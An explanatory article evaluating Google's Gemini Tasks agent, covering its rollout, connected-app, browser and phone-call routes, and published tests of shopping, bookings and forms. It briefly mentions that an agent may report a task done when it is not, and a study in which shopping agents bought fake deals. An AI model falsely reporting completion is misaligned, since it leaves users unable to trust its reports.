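# How well Gemini Tasks completes real errands on websites

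## What is Gemini Tasks, and how does it carry out an errand?

Gemini Tasks is a mode of Google's Gemini app in which the AI carries out a job for the user. Someone who needs a phone charger can get a list of chargers and some advice in the app's ordinary Chat mode, but in Task mode they can ask Gemini to buy one. Gemini will then look for a suitable one, fill in the order and pay once the user approves. Technopolis News' *Google widens Gemini Tasks access on its new Hydrogen model* (2026) likens this to basic secretarial work, which fits Google's advertising that Gemini can phone businesses for appointments, sign into websites and pay through Google Pay.

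Software like this is called an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions, such as clicking, typing or sending, to reach a goal that a user has set. An agent can use the same language model as a chatbot, but it runs the model in a loop. The model reads a web page or a calendar and picks an action, ordinary software performs that action, and the model then reads the result and picks the next one. The loop runs until the model reaches the goal, needs something from the user, or stops without finishing. A user can ignore a wrong sentence from a chatbot, but an agent's mistake can lead to a wrong order. An early mistake also tends to go uncorrected. For example, if the agent adds a battery of the wrong size to the cart, that battery is likely to still be there at checkout.

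### From Gemini Agent to Gemini Tasks

Google released the first version, called Gemini Agent, on 18 November 2025. It ran on desktop computers for US subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's most expensive plan. According to Android Authority's *Google debuts Gemini Agent* (2025), it could open its own browser, scroll and click, but it had no access to the user's saved logins. This made it less versatile but also less risky. In one sample prompt from Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, the user requests an iced latte from the nearest drive-through, with the order filled in so that they only have to confirm it.

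Gemini Spark followed in May 2026. Google presented it at I/O, its yearly developer conference, as a personal agent that works around the clock. Engadget's *Google's Gemini Spark is an agentic AI assistant* reported that it would go to testers first and to US Ultra subscribers a week later. It could take on single jobs as well as recurring ones, such as checking each month's credit card bill for hidden fees. Das Gupta (2026) reported that it ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash inside Antigravity, Google's harness (the software that performs the actions a model picks).

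At first, the price kept most people from using Spark. APH Networks' *Google's Gemini Spark Agentic AI Assistant Now Rolling Out to More Users*, quoting PCMag, put the Ultra plan at $99.99 a month and the AI Pro plan, which gained Spark in July, at $19.99. Google's change log, *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), dates the start of US Pro access to 16 July, while 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark rolling out to Google AI Pro users in the US* was still reporting the rollout a week later. Google often releases features to accounts gradually, so two reviewers writing in the same week may well have had different versions.

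The most important change for errands probably came at the end of July, when Google linked Spark to its Chrome browser. Thurrott (2026) reported that, with the user's permission, Spark could now use saved passwords and accounts the user had already logged into. This removed the main limit of Gemini Agent. Google's own examples were still rather modest: scheduling apartment viewings, or researching flights and "starting the booking process".

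In October, the app's buttons stopped using the name Spark. Li (2026), in *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app*, described two buttons above the text box, "Chat" and "Task", and noted that Task is Gemini Spark. Kerns (2026), in *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier*, confirmed that the new button is on both iPhones and Android phones. Reviews of Spark from the summer therefore cover an earlier version of Gemini Tasks and are relevant evidence.

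On 17 November, Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the Gemini app, announced the free version for the US, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India in a company blog post, *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026). Free users get Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google had released five days earlier. Newzroom dot Africa's *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a faster, lower-cost model* (2026) describes it as a faster, cheaper member of the Gemini 4 family for everyday coding, agent work and office tasks. Some other features began in the US only. Google never listed them, but Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, used footnotes to identify them as phone calls to businesses, instructions by text message and forwarded emails. Rijo found no statement of where payments are available.

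*Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google had added 184 more markets by 3 December. *Gemini Tasks Is Now Free in 190 Countries* (Kowalski, 2026) puts the total at 190, with the EU and the UK still excluded, and reports that a free account can run a scheduled job at most once a day. Simons attributes Europe's exclusion to privacy rules, though that seems to be a guess. Woodward said only that Google hoped to enable Europe next.

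The date of a review is especially important here because, between May and November, the model changed, the browser gained access to passwords, and the price fell from about $100 a month to nothing. An errand that failed at a login page in June might succeed today. A success on a paid plan in August may not carry over to the free version on Hydrogen, because a newer model can still be smaller or cheaper.

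### Connected apps, browsers and phone calls

Suppose a user asks for a table for four on Friday evening. Gemini might book it through a software link with the reservation service OpenTable, fill in the form on the restaurant's website, or, in the US, phone the restaurant. These methods require different things from the user and fail in different ways.

A connected app is a service that Gemini reaches through a software link agreed with the service's owner, without using the visible website. Most of the connected apps listed in Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* are Google's own, including Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Maps, Flights and Hotels. Through the Calendar link, Gemini can look up free slots and create, move or cancel events. Requests and answers use a fixed format, so Gemini doesn't have to find buttons or close pop-ups, which ought to make this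 the most dependable route.

The user's part is small. Someone who wants Gemini to handle email and appointments has to connect Google Workspace, the family of services that includes Gmail and Calendar, to the Gemini app. Gemini asks for a review before it edits a shared document. It can, however, make bulk changes to private entries in Google Tasks without asking. (Google Tasks is a to-do list, and an unlucky neighbour in name: Gemini Tasks can edit it, but they are separate products.)

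Spark links to fewer outside services than Google ones, and the outside links arrived later than the first reports suggested. Engadget wrote in May that Spark could link to OpenTable, Canva and Instacart "right now", but Google gave 1 July as the start date, so a reviewer who asked Spark for a restaurant table in June could not count on the OpenTable link. Since 29 June, users have also been able to add services themselves through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software, but this takes some technical confidence.

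For a business with no link, Gemini has to use the browser route, where it reads the website, clicks and types as a person would. It can do this in two places, and the difference between them explains many hand-backs, where the agent stops and leaves a step to the user.

The first place is a remote browser on Google's computers, so the work continues when the user's laptop is closed or phone is locked, which Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) stressed at the Australian launch. Each account has its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer that exists in software. On a first visit to a shop's site, the browser has none of the user's logins. According to Google, if the site offers "Sign in with Google", Gemini asks the user to confirm and signs in that way. Otherwise, the task stops until the user opens its side panel, takes over the remote browser, types the password on the page and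 gives control back. The browser keeps the resulting cookies (small files by which a site recognises a returning visitor), so the next errand at the same shop may not need a new sign-in, unless Google has deleted the cookies as a privacy measure.

The second place is the user's own copy of Chrome, under a feature called auto browse. Here Gemini can reach every site the user can, including those where the user is already signed in. With permission it can also take logins from Google's Password Manager. That removes the sign-in problem for many shops, at the cost of some conditions:

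- Chrome asks for permission the first time Gemini wants to browse on a given device, and Gemini asks again before each task that involves browsing.
- The computer has to stay awake with Chrome running.
- As of October, auto browse worked only in Chrome on a desktop computer.

If the laptop goes to sleep partway through an errand, Gemini may continue in the remote browser. Presumably it can then run into a sign-in page that it had avoided by using the local browser. Stopping the browsing in Chrome doesn't cancel the errand, because Gemini may try again through the remote browser or with another tool. To end the errand, the user has to press stop in the task itself.

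On either browser, Google tells users to take control and enter passwords and card numbers on the web page, not in the conversation with Gemini. Gemini may also pause by design and ask them to do this, and it asks for confirmation before purchases and form submissions.

The last route is to phone the business instead of using a website. Gemini calls through Duplex, Google's automated calling system, and the user supplies little more than the request and access to a calendar. This works only in the US, and Rijo lists Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska as states where it doesn't work. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Gemini immediately disclosed that it was an AI when it called two car dealerships for Woodward, and businesses can opt out of such calls.

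A report that "Gemini couldn't book the table" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which route Gemini took. The restaurant may have had no link with Google, its website may have required a password, or nobody may have picked up the phone, and only some of these failures are evidence about the AI.

### Screen automation on Android phones

Reviewers often discuss Tasks together with screen automation, a similar-looking Gemini feature that taps and scrolls inside phone apps for the user. Google (2026) previewed screen automation in February, before Spark existed, with examples such as booking a ride home or reordering a meal on DoorDash, a food delivery service.

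The June version of Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* says that Gemini's screen automation requires a Pixel 10 series phone or a Samsung Galaxy S26, and an adult user in the US or South Korea. It runs the app in a virtual phone on the device, so the owner can keep using the real screen. In the settings, the user sets the permission to "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Do not allow". If Gemini can do the job through a connected app, it does that instead.

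Users normally take the last step themselves. Google tells them to confirm the ride or place the order, and warns that items may otherwise stay in the cart. A test of screen automation that ends with a full cart has gone as far as the feature is meant to go, so that result shouldn't count for or against Gemini Tasks.

The names are easy to confuse because Google also markets the phone feature as "task assistance", in *Task Assistance with Gemini*. A review that describes a Pixel or Galaxy phone tapping through a ride or food app is almost certainly about screen automation, whatever name appears in the headline.

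### Five stages and three outcomes

"It worked" can mean that Gemini found the right product, that it filled the cart, or that a parcel arrived. Splitting every errand into the same five stages makes tests by different people easier to compare.

1. Understand the request, and ask when something necessary is missing, such as a size, a date or a budget.
2. Find the options and choose among them.
3. Prepare the cart or the form, with the right item, quantity, address and time.
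4. Commit, by the click, message or spoken agreement that makes the thing binding.
5. Check that the result exists and matches the request.

Some errands make little use of some of the five stages. Adding a dentist's appointment to a calendar involves almost no choosing, and the only commitment is saving the entry. Booking a flight relies heavily on every stage, and a mistake in stage 3, such as a misspelt surname or the wrong Friday, can outweigh the value of the rest of the errand.

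An errand is finished if the result exists and matches the request, for example if the shop has the order, the restaurant has the booking, or the event is in the calendar. It counts as handed back ready for approval if Gemini has done the first three stages correctly and leaves the commitment to the user, and as a failure otherwise.

If Gemini asks "shall I buy this?", the user agrees and Gemini places the order, the errand is finished, because the user only approved the purchase and Gemini made it. If the user has to press the shop's own "Buy" button, Gemini has handed the errand back. If the user types a password to sign in and Gemini carries on to the end, the errand is finished with help, and a careful reviewer will mention the help. If Gemini never gets past the sign-in page and the cart is empty, it has failed, even if it explains why.

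A cart with the wrong item in it is also a failure, even if Gemini presents it as ready. So is a wrong order, which is worse than no order because somebody has to return the item. Google lists "Confirming a task is done when it's not" among the possible mistakes of screen automation, and a hurried tester can easily miss this one. Nothing suggests that a browser agent avoids the same error, so a tester has to confirm stage 5 with an order number or a confirmation email rather than Gemini's own report.

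Hand-backs have their own category partly because they can be what Google intends, and it would be odd to mark an agent down for declining to spend money unsupervised. Their value to the user also varies a great deal. A user who only has to click once on a correct cart may save twenty minutes of searching, but one who had to watch the whole process saves less. And because a test that ends in a hand-back leaves the last two stages untried, it can show that Gemini shops well but not that it can complete a purchase.

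### Google's charger, stage by stage

In his November announcement, Woodward described how Gemini bought him a USB-C charger. The table below gives Google's account of the purchase, as Newsroom America summarised it and as Steele (2026) reported it in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*. The right-hand column lists what an outside tester would want to check before accepting the result.

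| Stage | Google's account | What a tester would check |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Gemini asked follow-up questions about wattage and colour | Whether it would also have caught a missing detail that mattered more, such as the plug type |
| Find and choose | Gemini compared chargers, looking for the best price | Which shops it searched, and whether a person could find the same charger for less |
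| Prepare | Gemini found a discount code that took off an extra $10 | Whether the cart held the right model and the right delivery address |
| Commit | Gemini checked out through Google Pay; by design it asks for approval before it clicks "Buy" | Who made the final click, and how often the user had to step in before it |
| Check | Receipts and tracking information go to Google Wallet, Google's app for cards and tickets | Whether the charger that arrived was the one requested |

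If the account is accurate, Gemini completed the errand well. It asked sensible questions and found a discount code that a busy person wouldn't bother to look for. The account shows that all the pieces can work together at least once.

The example can't show much more than that, because Woodward runs the product and picked the example. A charger is also about as easy to shop for as anything, because two or three specifications settle the choice, many shops stock it, and a mistake costs little money. Running shoes or a gift for someone with particular tastes would be a much harder test of the second stage.

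Google's Woodward wrote of the system's mistakes that "we haven't eliminated all of them", according to Newsroom America, and he asked users to flag problems with a thumbs-down. Google also says the agent sometimes hands the final click back to the user, Rijo reports.

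## How well does it shop?

In reviewers' published tests so far, Gemini can search several shops, choose a product and put it in a cart. It is less reliable with discounts and with details the user forgot to mention. It is still mostly unclear whether it can complete the purchase, because nobody outside Google seems to have published an example of Gemini Tasks paying for an order through Google Pay.

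In *Google just made its AI agent free*, published on the technology site TechRadar three days after the free version's release, Schwartz (20 November 2026) suggested five everyday jobs for Gemini Tasks. TechRadar's headline for social media said that the feature "can actually do it for you" and that Schwartz had been "putting it to the test". This is a favourable verdict on the feature in general, but neither the headlines nor the summary gives the outcome of a purchase, so there is no order to count as finished, handed back or failed. Schwartz's test from the summer is more useful because it follows one purchase from the request to the cart.

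### A television from four shops

Coimbra and Dsilva (2026) announced on 30 July, in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*, that Spark could work in the user's own Chrome browser. Schwartz tried it on hearing the news, so the test in TechRadar's *I tried Gemini Spark in Chrome* probably took place within days of the announcement.

Schwartz asked Gemini to compare prices for a 65-inch television at Amazon, Best Buy, Costco and Walmart. Gemini also had to look for promo codes, calculate the price after discounts and prepare for checkout. It worked through the shops' websites while Schwartz watched. It then chose a television, added it to the cart and stopped for approval before any step involving payment.

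This errand counts as handed back ready for approval because the article doesn't mention an order. The test ended at the cart partly because a reviewer who doesn't need a new television has good reason not to buy one, so it doesn't show whether Gemini would have completed the checkout.

Schwartz was happy with the result and called the pause before payment "exactly the right balance". However, the article leaves out the brand, the price, the shop and whether any promo code worked, so readers can't judge whether Gemini found a good deal. Suppose one shop lists a television at $520 and charges $60 for delivery, while another lists the same model at $550 with free delivery. An agent that compares only the listed prices will pick the first shop, and the user will pay $30 more. Costco complicates the comparison further because it sells mainly to paying members.

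The cheapest 65-inch television may not be a good deal for the user, because sets of that size range from basic models to ones that cost several times as much. Schwartz doesn't mention Gemini asking any follow-up questions about budget or picture quality. In Google's own example, Gemini asked about wattage and colour before it bought a charger, a much simpler product.

The test is still decent evidence that Gemini can handle the tedious part of shopping. It navigated four large websites with different layouts and put an item in a cart. Schwartz was satisfied with the item, which suggests that it wasn't absurd but doesn't show that it was the best choice. Shopping for the television was one of only three errands in the article (the others were a family day out and a library card form), and Schwartz reports one run of each.

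### Drugstore coupons and a price watch

The technology site TechCrunch had early access to Spark in late May, two months before Google linked it to Chrome. *I put Google’s 24/7 AI assistant Gemini Spark to work* (2026) therefore describes modest requests, and none of the shopping requests involved placing an order.

For an ordinary trip to Walgreens, a US drugstore chain, the reviewer asked Gemini to suggest products based on the week's deals and on coupons to "clip", or activate in the shop's app. Gemini listed sale products that matched the reviewer's needs, along with coupons for extra savings. It also explained how to combine promo codes on one item by ordering online for pick-up and spending more on personal care products.

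One of those codes was invalid, although the reviewer had met the conditions Gemini gave for it. Other offers, including a buy-one-get-one-free deal, made up for the loss. Gemini completed the research with one mistake. It did not attempt the purchase, because it only had to find and choose, and the reviewer did the rest.

Errors like this are probably common with promo codes, since old codes stay on the web long after they expire. An agent can avoid them by testing a code in the shop's cart before recommending it. Gemini had a better chance of doing that after Google linked it to Chrome. It has found a working discount code at least once, according to Woodward's account of the charger.

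The reviewer's other shopping request was to watch the price of an expensive eye cream and send an alert if it fell below a target. Gemini set up the watch but scheduled price checks only once every two weeks. The reviewer doubted that this was often enough to catch a deal, and the odds support this doubt. Checking every two weeks gives a 3 in 14 chance (about 21%) of catching a three-day sale that starts at a random time and a 50% chance of catching a week-long one, while checking daily would catch both.

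The alert had not come when the reviewer published the article. That is little evidence of how well Gemini works, because the reviewer admitted that the target price was probably too low, even after raising it by $10. But Gemini's plan had a weakness. The user hadn't specified how often to check the price, and Gemini chose an interval that didn't suit the purpose. A user who notices this can ask for daily checks, but one who doesn't look at the schedule may assume that no alert means no sale.

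### Groceries and coffee in phone apps

In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, published by Android Authority on 27 November, Singh (2026) tested screen automation, a phone feature that is easy to confuse with Gemini Tasks. The November update had just brought the feature to the Pixel 10 in India, Japan and the UK. Singh had to give permission separately for each app.

Singh first asked Gemini to find Uber rides to the airport and check whether prices were unusually high. Gemini went through the same screens Singh would have used, then listed the price of each type of vehicle and reported no surge pricing. This completed the errand, because Singh had asked only for information.

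Singh then asked Gemini to add some groceries in Blinkit, an Indian delivery app, and to repeat a coffee order from a few weeks earlier in Zomato, an Indian app for restaurant food. Both results were satisfactory, though they took "a bit of back-and-forth". Screen automation leaves the final payment to the user, so Gemini handed both orders back ready for approval.

Repeating an order is about the easiest kind of shopping. The shop, drink and size are the same as last time, and the app probably has the right address. Gemini has to find the old order and check that everything is still available, but it doesn't need to compare products or work out what the user likes.

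These results show that a Gemini model can operate a shopping app, but they aren't results for Gemini Tasks. One of Singh's findings does matter for Tasks, which is that Google's own services worked perfectly through software links, but other companies' apps were more frustrating to use that way than through screen automation. Links to outside services may offer only some of the visible app's features, though Singh doesn't say whether that was the cause.

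### Purchases through Google Pay

According to Steele, Google added the ability to make purchases to Tasks on 17 November, so the summer tests could not have ended in a Google Pay purchase. The only recorded purchase since then appears to be Woodward's charger, which is Google's own example.

The new feature was less than three weeks old in early December, so the lack of independent purchases isn't strong evidence that it shops poorly. Shoppers are also cautious about letting AI buy things for them. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction. Wahba expected this holiday season to be more of a "dress rehearsal" for shopping agents than a debut.

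A proper test could be inexpensive. A reviewer could ask Gemini to buy a returnable item for about $15 and note whether Gemini or the reviewer makes the final click. The reviewer would then compare the price Gemini quoted with the charge on the card, and the contents of the parcel with the request. Newsroom America reports that users can set a hard spending cap in advance, which would limit the damage from a bad purchase but wouldn't prevent every one. For example, a $20 cap won't stop Gemini from buying a $15 cable with the wrong plug.

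The table puts the tests side by side.

| Test | Request | Where Gemini stopped | What was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCrunch, late May 2026 | Deals and coupons at Walgreens | After giving suggestions, as requested | One promo code was invalid | Research finished, with one mistake; no purchase tried |
| TechCrunch, late May 2026 | Alert when an eye cream gets cheaper | Watch running, no alert yet | Checked only every two weeks | Unfinished at publication |
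| TechRadar, around the start of August 2026 | Best deal on a 65-inch television from four shops | Item in cart, waiting for approval | No mistake reported, but no price or model given either | Handed back ready for approval |
| Woodward, November 2026 (Google's own example) | Buy a USB-C charger | After paying through Google Pay | No mistake reported | Finished, by Google's account |
| Schwartz, 20 November 2026 | Five everyday jobs | No outcome in headline or summary | No outcome in headline or summary | Not placed |
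| Singh, 27 November 2026 (screen automation) | Ride prices in Uber | After giving the prices, as requested | No mistake reported | Finished |
| Singh, 27 November 2026 (screen automation) | Groceries, and a repeat coffee order | At the payment page | Some back-and-forth | Handed back ready for approval |

### Which mistakes recur?

The reviewers found few mistakes, but they ran few tests, and most reported their results imprecisely. Larger experiments on shopping by AI models help show which of these mistakes are typical.

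In the two-week price watch, Gemini filled a gap in the request without asking. In a similar case from the same TechCrunch review, it searched for summer activities for a teenager and left out the costs and dates. The reviewer had forgotten to ask for them, but most parents would need to know the cost before choosing an activity.

*AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports a direct test of this weakness, in which the card company Visa had 22 AI agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. The customer was another AI agent, which revealed only some of its needs. A television, for example, might have to work with a child's games console, come with a 30-day return window and support Dolby Vision, a video format. The shopping agent had to discover the other needs through conversation, in a reasonable time, and then buy a product that met them.

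The agents succeeded about 57% of the time. In many of the failures, they bought the wrong product or didn't suggest anything suitable. An agent running on Google's Gemini 4 tied for first place with one from Meta, at 82%. A Claude agent scored 76% and an OpenAI agent 64%.

Roberts reports 15 shopping trips per agent, but 82% of 15 isn't a whole number. The scores of 82%, 76% and 64% do fit 45 trips per agent, or 15 for each of the three products, with 37, 34 and 29 successes. If that reading is right, even the Gemini agent failed on 8 of its 45 trips.

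The Gemini score is encouraging, but it probably overstates what a free user can expect. Roberts's article appeared on 5 November, before Google released Hydrogen, the model behind the free version. The five most expensive models in the experiment averaged 67%, and the five cheapest averaged 50%. Visa also concentrated on finding the right product, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model gets through a real shop's checkout.

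The invalid Walgreens code is a different kind of mistake, because Gemini had the information it needed from the user but got a fact about the offer wrong. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) describes a study of such facts by Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims. It asked free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 shopping questions, five times each. For 86% of the questions, it found a recurring factual conflict, often over prices or specifications.

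That figure covers four services in free and paid versions, and one wrong version is enough to cause a conflict, so it isn't Gemini's error rate. If eight versions each got a fact right 80% of the time, independently, at least one would be wrong about 83% of the time. The startup also sells a remedy for the problem it measured. And the study tested chat answers, whereas an agent with a shop's page open can read the current price. Still, the study makes it unlikely that the bad coupon was a one-off.

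Shopping agents can also fall for fake deals. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) tested nine AI models on a total of 6,156 shopping runs. They bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus never fell for it. Reviewers of Gemini Tasks haven't reported this mistake, but they haven't reported testing for it either. The risk is greatest when the user asks for the lowest price, as people shopping for televisions and chargers tend to do. A scammer can set a fake offer's price as low as they like, so an agent that ranks offers by price alone will put it at the top.

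The user can catch some of these mistakes when Gemini asks for approval. If a promo code is invalid, the total in the cart doesn't fall, and an obviously fake deal should look suspicious to anyone who checks the seller. The wrong television is harder to spot, because the cart may show only a name, a photo and a price. The user has to open the product page to find out whether the television works with the games console or can be returned within 30 days, which repeats part of the research Gemini was meant to do.

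## How well does it book, phone and fill in forms?

Many bookings require no payment up front, so Gemini can in principle complete them without reaching a payment page. In the published tests, it does the preparation well, and in one of them it may have reserved a restaurant table. The clearest completed booking is again Google's own example, a car service that Gemini arranged by phone. Nobody outside Google seems to have published a test of phone calls made through Gemini Tasks.

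### A family day out

TechRadar's most useful booking test appears in the same summer article as its television-shopping test. The reviewer asked Gemini (then called Spark) to plan a day out for two adults and two toddlers. Gemini compared opening hours, checked travel times and put the stops in a sensible order. It also found a restaurant that took online reservations and got museum tickets ready to buy.

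The review doesn't make clear whether Gemini actually booked the table. The reviewer writes that Gemini "reserved it" and, in the same sentence, that it asked for approval of "the bookings". Gemini may have booked the table outright, because that cost nothing, and asked only about the tickets. Or it may have filled in the restaurant's form and waited for approval of both the table and the tickets. The plural "bookings" suggests the second reading, as does Google's rule that Gemini asks before it submits a form, but "reserved" would be an odd word for a form that nobody had sent. The reviewer doesn't mention a confirmation email from the restaurant, which would have settled the question.

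If the family thinks they have a table but Gemini never sent the form, they will arrive with two toddlers and find they have no reservation. If Gemini booked without asking and the family then changes plans, they have to remember to cancel, and some restaurants charge for a missed booking.

A day out is also harder than a single booking because its parts depend on each other. Suppose Gemini reserves lunch for 12:30 and prepares museum tickets for 10:30. If the tickets sell out while Gemini waits for approval and the next available entry is at noon, the lunch reservation is too early. An agent can reduce this risk by getting one approval for the whole plan and then starting with the booking most likely to sell out. The reviewer reports no such problem, but it couldn't have arisen because the test as described ended before anyone bought the tickets.

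The Verge's *Gemini Spark is the most impressive and terrifying AI experience I’ve had*, from June, supports the favourable view of Gemini's planning. Its reviewer had found earlier AI trip planners useful only for the most obvious sights in any city, but had "a very different experience" with Spark. This is encouraging for the first two stages of an errand, understanding the request and choosing among options, but it is weak evidence about bookings. In June, Spark could not yet use the logins saved in Chrome, so it could not have continued on a hotel site that required its own account until the user signed in.

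### A library card

TechRadar's third errand for Gemini was to apply for a library card for the reviewer's child. Gemini checked that it had the right address and other details, opened the library's website and filled in the form. It stopped on the final page and waited for approval to submit it. This counts as handed back ready for approval, since the reviewer doesn't say whether the application was submitted or whether the library issued a card.

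Gemini is well suited to forms like this because most of the answers are already in the user's Google account, and the user can quickly spot a wrong postcode. It is more likely to get the child's date of birth wrong, because a parent's account mostly holds the parent's details.

The reviewer expects bigger time savings on medical and insurance forms, because checking a completed form is much faster than filling one in. This is probably right for names and addresses, but less convincing for questions that need judgement, such as when a symptom began or whether an old injury counts as an existing condition. The user still has to work out those answers, and a plausible answer already in the box makes it tempting not to. Mistakes are also more serious than on a library form, where they mean another email from the library, because an error on an insurance form could lead the insurer to reject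 a claim.

### What happens when Gemini phones a business

Plenty of garages, hairdressers and small restaurants have no booking page. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You*, describes calls as the route for these cases. GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) sets out most of the procedure from Google's instructions, and Google's dealership example fills in the rest:

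1. The user describes the job, and Gemini finds a suitable business, for example on Google Maps.
2. Gemini shows the user the number it will dial and the information it will share. The user approves this brief or adds to it.
3. Gemini dials. It tells whoever answers that they are speaking to Google's AI assistant on a recorded line.
4. It waits on hold if necessary, then makes the request.
5. If the business offers something different, Gemini can accept it when the brief allows it. If the offer falls outside the brief, Gemini ends the call and reports back.
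6. The user gets a summary and a transcript, and Gemini can put the appointment in the calendar.

Users approve phone bookings much earlier than website bookings. On a website, Gemini can fill in the whole form before asking for approval, so the user agrees to a specific time and price. For a phone call, the user has to approve a range of acceptable outcomes before the business has offered anything. Gemini can then complete the booking without interrupting the user, but careless instructions can lead it to hand the task back unnecessarily or book an appointment the user doesn't want.

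Suppose the user asks for a table at 7:00 and the restaurant only has one at 7:30. Gemini can take it if the user's instructions allow for that time, but otherwise the user may lose a table they would happily have accepted. Asking for "any time on Friday evening" avoids that problem but also permits a table at 9:45, which is too late for a family with toddlers.

Gemini always hands the task back to the user when a booking requires a deposit, because it can't pay or give a card number over the phone. *Google整合Gemini與Duplex 推AI代打電話預約功能* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that Gemini doesn't disclose sensitive account data on calls either. This is a sensible precaution, but an unfinished booking is less useful to the user than a full shopping cart, because the restaurant may give the last table to the next caller, while the cart will probably still be there in an hour.

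GeekRadar recommends checking the transcript for what the restaurant agreed to, especially if it could only offer a place on the waiting list, which a hasty reader could mistake for a booking. Even a perfect transcript can't show that the employee wrote the name in the diary. For an important dinner, a text message from the restaurant is better evidence.

### How Duplex learned to handle more kinds of calls

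Google's calling system, Duplex, is eight years old. Google Research's *Google Duplex* explained that the original version worked only in "closed domains", meaning subjects narrow enough for the developers to explore thoroughly, such as booking a haircut. It couldn't hold a general conversation, and extending it from restaurants to another trade required many new examples of calls.

By 2022, according to GeekRadar, Google was using LaMDA, one of its earlier language models, on live calls. LaMDA handled unpredictable wording while ordinary software tracked the conversation's progress. Google Research published the company's latest account, *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini*, on 20 November 2026, three days after Google added calls to Tasks. Citing that account, Faisal reports that Gemini 4 models, including Hydrogen and Neon, now do the understanding, planning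 and talking. The system can work from a written description of almost any job, such as arranging car maintenance around calendar clashes or asking for a table by the window.

Part of the difficulty of a phone call is interpreting pauses and background voices. The host may go quiet to check the diary, and a second voice may belong to a customer at the counter. An agent that treats every pause as its turn to speak will talk over the host. Google therefore uses separate audio and timing models alongside Gemini to determine when the agent should speak or wait.

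This explains why the new system should cope with more calls than the old one, but not how often it succeeds. GeekRadar points out that Google gives no success rate for bookings at noisy restaurants. Google's older post, *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier*, reported more than a million completed bookings, but the success rate also depends on the number of attempts. A million bookings would be an 80% success rate if there were 1.25 million attempts, and 25% if there were 4 million.

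People also made some of those early calls. Android Authority's *Google Duplex callers are sometimes actually humans* reports Google's explanation that the system checked each request and passed some to a human caller, for example if the name looked like a prank, the phone number was foreign or the restaurant was in a hotel. The old total therefore doesn't show what the AI did alone, and Google has since rebuilt the system.

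### Two car dealerships in under five minutes

Google's demonstration of the new calls, like the charger example, comes from Woodward. According to Newsroom America, Woodward asked Gemini to phone the two nearest dealerships and book an early Friday service for a 2019 Honda Odyssey. Gemini called both at once and waited on hold. In less than five minutes, it had made an appointment and added it to the calendar.

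According to this account, Gemini finished the errand, and it is a better showcase than the charger. Waiting on hold is tedious for a person but takes none of the user's time if Gemini does it, and most people can't make two calls at once.

Calling two businesses also improves the odds of success. If each call had a 60% chance of ending in a suitable appointment, and the calls were independent, at least one would succeed 84% of the time. So the demonstration could have succeeded even if one of the two calls failed. But if both dealerships offer a slot at the same moment, Gemini must decline one, or the user will have two appointments for one car. Newsroom America's account mentions only one booking, but a tester should check the second transcript too.

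The closest independent test is of an older Google feature. In Tom's Guide's *I couldn’t find a Labubu toy anywhere*, the reviewer used AI calls through Google Search to look for the popular toy and quickly located one. This shows that Duplex can reach a real shop and bring back a useful answer. But a stock check is easier than a booking, because the task is done once the employee answers, and Duplex doesn't have to weigh a counteroffer or commit to anything.

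A third calling feature, for Google's Pixel 11 phones, is easy to confuse with the one in Tasks. Blake (2026) reports in *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait* that it calls from the user's own number, shows a live transcript and has a "Take over" button. A user who is listening could presumably take over to pay a deposit and complete a booking that Gemini would otherwise have to abandon. Reviews of the Pixel feature may therefore show more successes than Tasks would have on the same calls.

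Whether a call succeeds also depends on the person who answers. TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026) reports that businesses began hanging up on a rival caller, Meta's Muse, when they realised it was an AI. Meta then tried human contractors, but stopped because of privacy concerns and trouble with some call centres. Google's calls also begin by disclosing that the caller is an AI, so some businesses probably hang up on them sometimes too, though Woodward's two dealerships are too few to show how often.

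### Where Gemini can't call

Google limits calls through Tasks to the US and requires an adult user with a personal account and a device set to English. Gemini calls only businesses that Google has verified. Google excludes Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska, the same five states it lists as exclusions for calls it makes from Search and Maps. As of late November, I found no date for bringing the calls to Canada, although the rest of Tasks already works there.

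The state limits are much older than Tasks. When Duplex reached 43 states in March 2019, Fortune (2019) listed those five as exceptions, along with Kentucky and Texas. A Google spokesperson said the company wanted to "carefully respect local/state laws" and had no timeline for full coverage. That is probably still the reason, but the spokesperson didn't identify the laws. Recording rules can't be the whole explanation, because California, which requires everyone on a confidential call to agree to recording, isn't on the list. Restrictions on automated calls seem more likely, though this is a guess.

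Businesses everywhere else can refuse the calls. Google's instructions for owners say they can either say something like "Please stop calling my business" during a call or switch off bookings and inquiries from customers in the advanced settings of their Google Business Profile, the page that controls their listing. Google also says it limits repeated calls for the same information and avoids calling late at night or early in the morning.

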